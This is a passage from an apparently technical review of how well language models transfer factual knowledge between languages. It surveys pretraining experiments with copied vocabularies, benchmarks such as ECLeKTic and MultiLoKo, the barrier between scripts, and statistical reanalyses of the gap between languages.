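Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the English questions about facts it has never read. After 1,000 English exposures it answers 90% correctly, a gain of 0.05 percentage points per exposure. After 1,000 Arabic exposures and none in English it answers 45% correctly, a gain of 0.005 points per exposure. The score is 0.005 / 0.05, or 10%, so an Arabic exposure improves English accuracy a tenth as much as an English one does. The score would be 100% if the language of the text made no difference, and 0% if reading a fact in Arabic didn't help the model answer in English. The published scores average the results for both directions.

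The real model did much worse than this example. According to the fitted line, 1,000 English exposures raised its English accuracy by 49 points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. Transfer averaged 0.9% over both directions, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so there may have been none. Transfer was 1.9% between English and Russian, and 5.9% between English and Arabic in the seven-billion-parameter model.

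None of these models had any instruction or preference tuning, so those stages can't have caused the failure. Training on Arabic did help the model predict English text slightly better, although it apparently didn't transfer facts. The model's perplexity on English text, a measure of prediction error, was 20.51 when it had read only the English half of the data and 19.53 when it had also read the Arabic half.

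### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in many ways that could block transfer. To isolate the effect of using different tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. They added a second set of 65,536 tokens to the original vocabulary of the same size and used it for half of the text. If "apple" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 66,036 in the second. Both copies had the same grammar and split text into tokens in the same way.

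The score was −2.6%. Scores slightly below zero are noise. The larger model did no better, at −1.5%. Even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%. Separate tokens were enough to stop facts from transferring between two otherwise identical languages.

The researchers then looked at the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The embeddings for the two copies had similar structures, and a single linear transformation could line them up fairly well. But the model had in effect learned English twice, without placing matching tokens near each other. The similarity between matching tokens was 0.012, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical.

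Forcing the copies to share part of each embedding helped, though not in proportion to the amount shared. The score was 8.6% when they shared a fifth of the numbers and 82.7% when they shared half. Sharing whole tokens also worked well if the tokens were common. Sharing only the most frequent 2%, which make up about half of ordinary text, raised the score to 59.9%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change independently during training, the score was 78.6%.

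Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, also copied a vocabulary, training models of up to about one billion parameters on as many as eight copies of English. They measured how well the models predicted text, not which facts the models had learned. In one comparison, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to predict text as accurately with eight copies as with one.

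They also tried adding translations, in which the same passage appeared in one copy and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies this did not improve their prediction of ordinary text. It helped only with eight copies, or with six and strong weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small. A model can therefore translate between two languages and still learn each of them separately. Evidence from real languages is consistent with this. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing bilingual documents from the training text reduced translation scores by 56% but cross-lingual question-answering scores by less than 10%.

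The balance between the copies matters too. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on two copies of English in equal amounts did worse than two separate models, each trained on one half of the text. But when one copy made up 90% of the text, the model learned the rarer copy as well as if it had read twice as much of it. Gaber and colleagues used equal amounts, so their mix may have been unfavourable. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish whether imbalance helped with real languages.

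*PreAlign* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which facts did not transfer. The model had 150 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of English but only 100 million of copied English. The ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another transferred well. After training on this task in ordinary English, the model scored 79.8% in English and 74.9% in the copy. But when it was trained on invented facts in English only and tested on them in the copy, it scored 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Training the model to represent matching words alike before pretraining, and occasionally swapping words between the copies during pretraining, raised this score to 90.3%. Facts can evidently transfer between copies if the model starts out with connections between matching words, but ordinary training did not create those connections.

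### Writing Arabic in English tokens

If separate tokens are also the obstacle for real languages, giving Arabic the same tokens as English should help. Gaber and colleagues tested this with word-wise translation, which replaces each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but keeps the Arabic grammar and word order. For example, the Arabic sentence for "the disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". Where two Arabic words have the same English translation, one gets a number, as in "dog1", so that software can convert the text back to Arabic. The dictionary covered 99.7% of the words in running Arabic text, and they spelled the rest in Latin letters.

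| Training text | Score, 360 million parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
| English and Arabic, word-wise translation | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| English and Arabic, shuffled dictionary | 3.0% | – |
| English and Arabic, transliteration | −0.3% | – |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | – |
| English and Russian, word-wise translation | 23.3% | – |
| English and Russian, shuffled dictionary | 3.6% | – |

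The controls in the table show that overlapping vocabulary helps only when the shared tokens mean the same thing in both languages. The shuffled version replaced each Arabic word with an English word of unrelated meaning, and most of the gain disappeared. Transliteration, which spells Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them, did not help, so the gain did not come just from writing the invented names in the Latin alphabet. A similar control with the two copies of English used one set of tokens for both but scrambled which token stood for what in the second copy. It scored −2.6%, the same as separate tokens.

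This is good evidence that separate tokens hold back transfer between real languages, but they are not the only obstacle. On the same measure, reading a fact in the other language still helped only about an eighth as much as reading it in the language of the question, or a quarter as much for Russian. Sharing half of each embedding brought the two copies of English to 82.7%, but English and Arabic only to 1.7%. Gaber and colleagues suggest that dictionary errors and differences in grammar may explain some of the remaining gap. The gain was also uneven, with transfer reaching 17.9% from Arabic to English but 7.3% from English to Arabic, the direction that matters more to most users.

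The exact scores depend heavily on the choice to fit a straight line. Accuracy actually rises steeply over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off, and the groups with 1,000 exposures dominate the fit. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a logarithmic curve that estimates how many native exposures each foreign exposure replaces. This curve matched the data better, but its values for English and Arabic were far lower, at 0.15% normally and 0.49% with word-wise translation. By that estimate, even with word-wise translation, reading a fact 1,000 times in one language is equivalent to reading it about five times in the other. That could still improve accuracy noticeably, because the first few exposures raise it the most.

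They prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its estimate of transfer unreliable. The 12.6% figure depends on this choice, but the benefit of shared meaning doesn't, because the two methods rank the main conditions in mostly the same order.

Another weakness is that each score comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of facts and questions but not variation between runs. The main results were still similar with a second set of invented facts about people with common names, where word-wise translation raised the English–Arabic score from 1.3% to 8.7%.

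### Deleting real facts from Persian text

A model reads each invented fact at most about 1,000 times per language, whereas real facts about famous people and places may appear in English text millions of times. To test whether such well-known facts transfer to Persian, Oji and colleagues deleted them from the Persian training text.

The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code and continued its training on about 55 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to keep it from forgetting what it had learned. They removed from the Persian text every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the 500 test facts. For each fact, the model chose among five answers in each language. The wrong answers were deliberately plausible, such as other Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian.

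The model got 258 of the 500 facts right in English, and it got 103 of those right in Persian too, a transfer score of 39.9%. Of the 242 facts it got wrong in English, it got 24.4% right in Persian. Random guessing would score 20%, but Oji and colleagues treat 26.0% as the practical floor, which is the original English model's score in Persian before any Persian training.

Persian training probably did make some English knowledge available, because the original English model had almost no difference (27.5% against 24.1%) where the trained model had 39.9% against 24.4%. If some facts were just easier to guess in any language, the original model should have shown a similar difference. If guessing gets 27.5% of the facts known in English right, then a rise to 39.9% means the model transferred about 17% of the facts it could not have guessed. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some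 of its correct English answers were lucky guesses.

Less thorough deletion would have given a misleading result. When the researchers removed only sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, the transfer score was 48.9%, but the model also did better on questions it couldn't answer correctly in English, probably because it had learned the link between subject and answer from neighbouring sentences. To check whether the smaller amount of Persian text mattered in itself, they removed a similar amount at random but kept every sentence about the test facts. Persian accuracy was then 47.2%, compared with 46.6% for the full text and 32.4% when they removed the subjects.

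Transfer was greatest for subjects common in English. Subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text scored near the floor, while those with between 100,000 and 10 million reached 46% to 51%. Persian figures and institutions, which had a median of 284 English mentions, scored 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for subjects known worldwide. But the 25.0% is very imprecise, because the model knew only about 24 of the Persian-related facts in English.

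Deleting every mention of a subject also makes the test harder, because the model has never seen a name like Einstein's in Persian spelling and must recognise the name as well as recall the fact. Oji and colleagues restored the names in sentences that revealed nothing about the tested facts. Accuracy fell when the test used statements but rose by about three points when it used questions, so it isn't clear how much the missing names mattered.

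### Does the gap close in larger models?

Li and colleagues also trained models of three sizes on real languages, giving each model 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million tokens each of Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian. They put invented facts only in the English text, then tested whether the model could pick the true statement out of four in each of the other languages, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy after ordinary multilingual training.

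| Parameters | Chinese | German | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.2% | 25.1% | 26.8% | 26.3% |
| 400 million | 37.8% | 39.5% | 36.1% | 37.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6% | 44.1% | 45.5% | 48.0% |

They conclude that larger models begin to connect languages without special help. Gaber and colleagues dispute this, partly because absolute accuracy also rises when a model gets better at learning facts. Suppose guessing scores 25% on planted facts, a small model scores 45% in English and 27% in Arabic, and a larger one scores 85% and 31%. The small model is 20 points above guessing in English and 2 in Arabic, and the larger one is 60 and 6 points above. The larger model has higher Arabic accuracy, but in both models the Arabic margin over guessing is a tenth of the English margin. The equivalence score is designed to remove this effect.

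This objection is sound in general, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The smallest model was at or barely above chance in all four languages, so it transferred almost nothing on any measure. The largest averaged 46.8%, about 22 points above chance. A perfect score in English would be 75 points above chance, so the gain in the other languages was at least 29% of the English gain. Transfer must therefore have grown relative to English as well as in absolute terms. That 29% is far above the 5.9% that Gaber and colleagues measured in a model with five times as many parameters.

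Differences in the experiments may explain some of this. Li and colleagues trained mostly on English and tested only transfer out of English, whereas Gaber and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each language and averaged transfer in both directions. The spelling of names could also matter. When a Chinese or Arabic question gives a name in Latin letters, the model can match it directly to the English text. Gaber and colleagues prevented this by changing the script. The German results are puzzling if shared tokens matter so much, because German shares many more tokens with English than Chinese does, yet the largest model did worse in German.

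The evidence against scale is also weak. Gaber and colleagues say that going from 360 million to seven billion parameters reduced the problem without solving it, based on the rise from 0.9% to 5.9%, but they also advise readers not to put weight on differences of a few points between single runs. Their clearer result is that size made no difference with two copies of English. Larger models probably transfer more between real languages, at least up to about a billion parameters, but size alone did not come close to eliminating the gap in any of these experiments. A fairer test would train English-heavy models at several sizes and measure them with the equivalence score.

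### From small bilingual models to frontier models

The largest model in these experiments has seven billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens. Frontier models are much larger and train on far more text, so any connection between languages that develops slowly has more time to form. Longer training may not help, though, since Howe and Wingate trained most of their small models far beyond the usual amount for their size and the copies stayed largely separate.

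Frontier models also learn dozens of languages, which may make them share more between languages, because a model with enough capacity to learn English twice may not have enough to learn it ten times. Schäfer and colleagues found that a model trained on ten equal copies of English learned each copy as well as if it had read about 1.7 times as much of it. With two equal copies, the model did worse than if it had been trained on each separately. Similarly, the translations that Howe and Wingate added helped only when there were many copies. Two languages in equal amounts may therefore be close to the worst case for sharing. But these experiments measured how well models predict text, which can improve without any transfer of facts, as the English–Arabic experiment showed.

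The tests also don't let the model reason before answering. They score a fixed set of answers by the probability the model assigns to each, so the model can't translate an Arabic question into English, recall the fact and translate the answer back. A frontier model can do this, and later training may teach it to do so routinely. Answering correctly this way would show that the model can use its English knowledge to answer Arabic questions, even if pretraining had stored the fact only in a form tied to English.

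## Question-answering tests of finished models

Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training text, and outsiders can't retrain these models on text they control. Outsiders can still test a model on facts that probably appeared in its training text in only one language. If the model answers correctly in another language, the knowledge has probably transferred. These tests can also let the model reason before it answers, which the pretraining experiments did not allow.

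### Finding facts that exist in one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. The researchers sampled 100 such articles per language from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions and added context that foreign readers would need, so that "Survivor" in a Hebrew question became the Israeli adaptation of "Survivor". The final test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

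*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) has 500 questions for each of 31 languages. The topics came from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and annotators rejected those that were well known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote questions about the remaining topics, such as a local Bengali radio station. Translators translated every non-English question into English, and the English questions into the other 30 languages. Unlike ECLeKTic, MultiLoKo doesn't require that a topic be missing from Wikipedia in other languages, so a model may have read some of these facts in English too.

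A third approach uses facts too recent to be in a model's training data in any language. For *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) collected films, music releases and sports results from at least six months after the model's training cutoff. One question asks for the final score when the Los Angeles Dodgers played the Toronto Blue Jays on 9 August 2025, with the options 5-1, 3-2, 4-0 and 6-5. The researchers first asked the model to summarise each item and discarded any it already had information about. They then trained it briefly on documents in one language and tested it in the others. This gives much better control over what the model was trained on, but it tests a model with extra training rather than the finished one.

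### How the tests score answers

ECLeKTic has two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and the target language. The transfer score counts only questions that it answered correctly in the source language:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n}, \qquad \text{transfer} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{source}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 39 of those 60 correctly in Japanese too. Its overall success is 39% (39 of 100) and its transfer score is 65% (39 of 60). Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives its accuracy in German, 60%. Another language model grades the answers by checking them against the relevant Wikipedia text.

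LiveCLKTBench uses the same two formulas on multiple-choice questions. MultiLoKo counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a listed answer after software removes differences such as punctuation. It reports average accuracy, the gap between a model's best and worst languages, and the "mother tongue effect", which is accuracy on questions in the language they came from minus accuracy on the same questions in English. If a model answers 34% of the Bengali questions correctly in Bengali and 28% in English, the effect is six percentage points.

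Exact matching can produce misleading transfer scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a mother tongue effect of 24 points, which made its transfer look like the worst of any model tested. But it had scored only 4.8% on the English questions because it didn't format its answers in a way the software could read. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their analysis of transfer.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

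The table gives early ECLeKTic results. The last column is the source-language accuracy, calculated from the two scores. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figures come from *ECLeKTic*, a blog post by Goldman and Shaham (2025) with the same title as the paper.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Implied source-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
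| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

Most of the improvement from Gemini 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro came from a higher transfer score, since accuracy in the source language rose by only about four points. Increasing model size seems to help less. In the Qwen 2.5 family, overall success continued to rise through the largest model, but the transfer score rose by only about seven points between 14 billion and roughly 72 billion parameters.

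MultiLoKo was harder, and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%. Its scores in its best and worst languages differed by 35 points, and its mother tongue effect was 6.1 points. Of the questions it answered correctly in either the original language or English, it answered 46% correctly in both. Hupkes and Bogoychev reasonably see this as poor transfer, but at those accuracies two unrelated sets of correct answers would overlap by only about 18%.

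Guo and colleagues used LiveCLKTBench to test six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Average transfer scores ranged from 57% to 75%, and scores were lower for Japanese and Chinese than among the European languages. These scores are high partly because each question has four options and the formula doesn't correct for guessing.

Guessing also distorts comparisons between topics. Gemma 2 9B had a transfer score of 81% for music and 62% for sports, but the sports facts may have been harder to learn and no harder to transfer. Its scores imply that it answered only about 43% of the sports questions correctly in the language of its extra training. If it had learned about 24% of the facts and guessed the rest, almost half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Its transfer score would then have been only about 66% even if everything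 it had learned had transferred.

Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran ECLeKTic on 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and Google's Gemma 4 family. They conclude that transfer has clearly improved over time, but more slowly with model size than they expected. They base this on a score adjusted for question difficulty, because the ordinary transfer score tends to rise whenever a model gets better in the source language. For example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an ordinary transfer score of 61%, compared with 53.5% for the 20-billion-parameter version, but their adjusted scores were about the same.

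The most recent comparison, *INCLUDE-2.0* (November 2026), suggests that the gap remains in frontier models. It reports that four frontier models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate on region-specific questions in the original language than in English. Of 20 open-weight models, 18 were more accurate in English, by up to 11 points.

That reversal doesn't mean the open-weight models transfer knowledge better. A model that is weak in Bengali may do better in English even on Bengali topics, because it parses the English questions more accurately. On those topics, weak Bengali lowers the Bengali score and poor transfer lowers the English score, so a model with both problems could score the same in both languages.

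### The script barrier

Goldman and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on the pair of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Both extremes are based on very few questions, since ECLeKTic has only 16 from German and 28 from Portuguese. Transfer was much better between languages that share a script, and this broader pattern is more reliable. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet and its scores were similar to theirs.

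The effect of script is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between languages. Models often read languages in non-Latin scripts less well, and languages that share a script are often related. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tried to separate these factors with a regression. They used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo results from five open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering: two Qwen3 models, GLM-4.5-Air, GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo 3.1 32B.

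In simplified form, the regression estimates the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \alpha + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 F + \beta_4 L + m + q$$

*R* is the model's accuracy in the question's language on Belebele, a reading test that supplies the passage and so needs no stored knowledge. *S* is 1 if the question's language and the source language share a script, *F* is 1 if they belong to the same family, and *L* is 1 if they are the same language. Each is otherwise 0. *m* allows for differences between models, and *q* for the difficulty of each source language's questions.

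| Factor | ECLeKTic | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy (*R*) | 0.999 | 0.937 |
| Same script (*S*) | 0.121 | 0.133 |
| Same family (*F*) | not significant | not significant |
| Same language (*L*) | not significant | not significant |

Accuracy is about 12 or 13 percentage points higher when the question's language shares a script with the topic's language. For a question about a German topic, the regression predicts that a model that reads Spanish and Korean equally well will be about 12 points more accurate in Spanish than in Korean. It predicts no reliable further gain from asking in German. Each point lost on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, goes with roughly one point lost on the knowledge questions.

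This fits the earlier evidence from OLMo's training run and from the experiments with separate tokens. The regression also shows that the barrier persists in much larger models that can reason before answering. Those models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question.

The size of the effect, 12 or 13 points, is less certain than its direction. The paper lists ECLeKTic accuracy separately for same-script and cross-script questions in three models, and the raw difference is only six to seven points. A version of the regression with standardised variables has an intercept of 0.452, which would normally mean an average accuracy of about 45%, but the three models' listed accuracies are only 21% to 28%. The regression may have used an easier set of questions or more lenient marking.

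Other studies suggest that models have more trouble recalling facts across scripts than reading them. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant text in its original language, its overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia documents, and only the non-English one contained the answer. The closed models did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the language of that document, while three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

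Models lose some comprehension outside English. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in different languages and had them answer in English. Scores were about 17% lower for articles in the 16 target languages than for articles in English. The researchers found no conclusive link between this loss and non-Latin scripts, which makes it less likely that the script barrier is just a reading problem.

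### Giving the model the original name

A cross-script question usually spells names differently from the text in which the model learned the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether this difference kept models from answering correctly by supplying the original spelling. They had Gemini 3 Pro pick out the key name in each source-language question, then started the tested model's reasoning with words such as "Okay, the key entity of the question in its source language is", followed by the name. The control used the same words without the name. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic.

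| Model | Cross-script, control | Cross-script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

Supplying the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on cross-script questions and 0.5 points on the others. Names are part of the problem, but supplying them closed only an eighth to two-fifths of the gap, depending on the model. The rest must have other causes. For instance, a model may recognise the name but still fail to retrieve the fact while reasoning in English.

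Some of the gain may also come from faults in the test. An obscure person or monastery may have no agreed spelling in another script, so even someone who knows the fact might not recognise the name. Goldman and colleagues also had annotators check the translations through English, which adds another chance for a name to change. Bandarkar and colleagues accept that ambiguous names could affect their regression, but argue that the name experiment avoids the problem because it compares the same questions with and without the name. That comparison removes differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show why the name helped, because supplying the original spelling would also repair a badly translated question.

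### Training models to question spellings

Bandarkar and colleagues then tried to teach models to work out the original name themselves. They had Gemini write questions in many languages, with examples of reasoning about which name an odd spelling might stand for. One example is a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out, with reasoning that this probably means the video game series "The Legend of Zelda". Before training, each model rewrote the examples in its own style, so that it would learn the approach without also having to learn a new way of writing. The researchers only spot-checked the answers for accuracy, since the aim was to teach the approach rather than new facts.

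Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on 599 examples and Qwen3-30B on 387, both with LoRA. Afterwards the models did begin by considering alternative spellings. They report that both models improved modestly on both tests, mainly on cross-script questions and in low-resource languages. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, or about 37 more correct answers out of 4,608. It gained 1.2 points in languages with non-Latin scripts and 0.7 in those with Latin script.

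They take this improvement of less than one point as a sign that developers could remove much of the script gap after pretraining with little effort, but it is weak support for that claim. They suggest that reinforcement learning might work better, but did not have the resources to try it. They compared the tuned models only with the originals, so some of the gain could have come from general practice at reasoning about multilingual questions. Comparing them with models trained on similar examples without the discussion of spellings would have tested this.

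### Missing facts and unreachable facts

These tests depend on guesses about the models' training data. Goldman and colleagues assume that a fact with an article in only one Wikipedia is common in that language elsewhere on the web and rare in the others. This will often be wrong for individual facts. A Japanese film magazine may have mentioned Brad Pitt's German voice actor, or someone may have added a Wikipedia article in another language since 2023. Goldman and colleagues also published the questions and answers in all 12 languages, so newer models may have been trained on them. Each of these would make transfer look better than it is.

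The low scores don't seem to be due to obscure subject matter. Goldman and colleagues built a second version of the test with 964 questions from widely read articles, and asked each question only in languages whose Wikipedias lacked the article. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%, close to its 65.0% on the original test.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret. If a model answers a question correctly in German but not in Japanese, it has probably stored the fact and failed to reach it from Japanese, though chance also plays a part because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it fails in both, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have failed to retrieve it. *INCLUDE-2.0* calls questions that models miss in both languages "knowledge-dark" and finds that they concentrate in particular countries.

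Hints can help the model recall some of these facts. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it could use knowledge from other languages barely helped, but naming the right language raised overall success from 34.5% to 41.4%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. The gain from the title is less convincing because the title can give away the answer, as it would for the question about Brad Pitt's German voice, where the title would be "Tobias Meister".

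*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* describes a test in which models are given neither the source language nor the title. The researchers asked models to think about where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in, and translate the answer back. On ECLeKTic questions asked outside the source language, this raised accuracy by 15 points over answering directly, to 53.1%. Reasoning only in the language of the question added six points, and reasoning in English added nine. Models told to reason in the source language scored 51.0%, slightly lower than when they chose the language themselves.

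Many of the original wrong answers therefore concerned facts that the models had stored. But some of the gain may come from better guessing, since a model that links a question to Japan can offer a Japanese name. The method also does not explain the remaining 47% of questions, which may concern facts that the models never learned or facts that can be retrieved only in some other way.

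## Statistical reanalyses of the language gap

In most tests of cross-lingual transfer, researchers ask a model each question once per language and count a wrong answer as a failure to transfer. But a language model's output is partly random, so a model that gets a Hebrew question wrong may get it right on the next try. Researchers in two Google DeepMind studies, which share an author, therefore asked each question ten times. One study concludes that knowledge usually does transfer between languages, and the other that the commonly used scores misrepresent progress.

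### Scattered answers and biased answers

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts with the question of when Kreeda Bharti was established. Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation whose only Wikipedia article is in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the right answer, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but is often wrong when asked in Hebrew.

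They argue that if the model recognised the name only in Hindi, its Hebrew answers would be guesses from anywhere in history and would centre on some other date, which they call bias. If the model had the knowledge but was less confident in it, its answers would scatter around 1992, which they call variance. They collected a hundred answers in each of several languages, and the answers centred on about 1992.

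Their general model works with the scores that a language model gives to each possible answer, where a higher score makes an answer more likely. In the source language, the scores vary randomly around an average *μ<sub>s</sub>* with variance *σ<sub>s</sub>*². In the target language, they come from a mixture of two distributions:

$$z_t \sim \pi\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\mu_s}{\tau},\ \eta\,\sigma_s^2\right) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_b,\ \sigma_b^2\right)$$

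The first part describes variance. It divides the source language's average scores by *τ*, which brings them closer together, and multiplies the noise by *η* (*τ* and *η* are both at least 1). The second part describes bias. Its average scores, *μ<sub>b</sub>*, do not depend on the source language and favour a different answer. The share of questions that follow the first part is *π*.

Repeated answers can separate variance from bias. Suppose that in Hindi the scores for 1992, 1990 and 1994 are 3, 1 and 1. Ignoring the noise, the model answers 1992 about 79% of the time. With the same scores and a *τ* of 3 in Hebrew, this falls to 49%, but 1992 is still the most likely answer. The most common of ten answers would therefore usually be 1992 in both languages, and they would agree more often than they do on single answers. If the Hebrew scores favoured 1984 instead, taking the most common answer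 would give 1984 more reliably, and the languages would agree less often.

Piratla and colleagues estimate that *π* is about 0.9 on ECLeKTic, the test built from topics with an article in only one language's Wikipedia. Their estimate is about 0.95 on a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU that mixes languages among the answer options. They conclude that variance causes most of the gap and recommend that developers fix it after pretraining.

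### Problems with the 90% estimate

For the ECLeKTic estimate, the researchers averaged answers instead of taking a vote, because the answers are free text. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists for ten answers in each language. They then counted the questions for which these averages were closer together than single answers were.

Averages of noisy points tend to move closer together even when the points centre on different places. If the right answer lies at (0, 0) on a map and a model that doesn't know it alternates between (3, 4) and (3, −4), each answer is 5 units away, but their average, (3, 0), is only 3 units away. The study would count this question as a case of variance, although the model never gets it right. An estimate of 0.9 is therefore compatible with considerable bias.

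The estimate also covers all questions, including those that a model already answers correctly in both languages. If a tenth of the questions were biased, they alone could produce a ten-point gap. The gap is smaller than ten points for three of the five models for which Piratla and colleagues list separate accuracies.

A model that doesn't know the answer is also unlikely to guess dates from anywhere in history. Even if it had never heard of Kreeda Bharti, it could tell that the question was about an organisation with an Indian name. Most such organisations date from the past century or so, so its guesses might still centre fairly near 1992.

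### Better evidence for scatter

About 18% of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a year, and these allow a cleaner test because software can compare the answers directly. Accuracy in the target languages rose as the number of answers per question increased to ten, and in three of four models it became statistically indistinguishable from accuracy in the source language. With only about 70 year questions, however, the test could miss a gap of several points.

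*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tested prompts that let models reason in another language. When models answered ECLeKTic questions directly outside the source language, they were right 38.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 50.6% when they answered 13 times in the question's own language and a selection step combined the answers. A single attempt was about as accurate when the researchers told the model to reason in the source language.

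This is good evidence that many wrong answers in these tests are due to chance in sampling. But combining answers would probably help in the source language too, so the gap would shrink by less than 12 points. A single attempt in a language the model chose did slightly better than combining 13 attempts and used far less computation.

Piratla and colleagues also tried to reduce variance within a single prompt by adding translations of the question. They left out translations in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original wording. The table shows ECLeKTic accuracy with no translations and with five.

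| Model | Source, none | Target, none | Source, five | Target, five | Gap, none | Gap, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 57.6% | 54.5% | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 36.3% | 39.8% | 41.5% | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 65.9% | 62.5% | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 44.3% | 30.9% | 51.4% | 42.9% | 13.4 | 8.5 |

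DeepSeek's accuracy rose the most in the target languages, by 12 points, but it also rose by seven points in the source language. In the two Gemini models, the gap shrank by well over half with no gain in the source language, which suggests that the models had stored many of the facts they seemed to lack.

The gain does not clearly show that variance was the obstacle, because a failure to recognise the Hebrew spelling of a name would produce the same gain. Each translation spells the names differently, which gives the model more chances to recognise them, and some translations are in English, where models tend to do better.

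Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. Using the original spelling of names in otherwise translated questions recovered 60% to 70% of the drop in Gemini 2.0 models. Bandarkar and colleagues recovered much less by supplying names in a model's reasoning, though they tested different models.

Yet models can recognise some names they have probably never read in the language of the question. One question was which part of the goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a site in India. The researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the model they tested answered correctly in almost every language. They say they don't know why answers vary more in target languages.

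They also found, as their model predicts, that the gap narrows as a language model becomes more confident in the source language. If a language model gives the same answer in all ten Hindi attempts, its most common answer in other languages usually matches. Double learning could also produce this pattern, because a fact that is common in Hindi text is more likely to appear in text in other languages.

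### Why perfect transfer can score two thirds

The second study, by Bajpai and colleagues, is about how to compare models. It starts from the observation that, across 20 models, accuracy in the target language rises almost linearly with accuracy in the source language, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on ECLeKTic and on each of two other tests. A model with better general knowledge will therefore do better in every language, even if it is no better at transferring knowledge between them.

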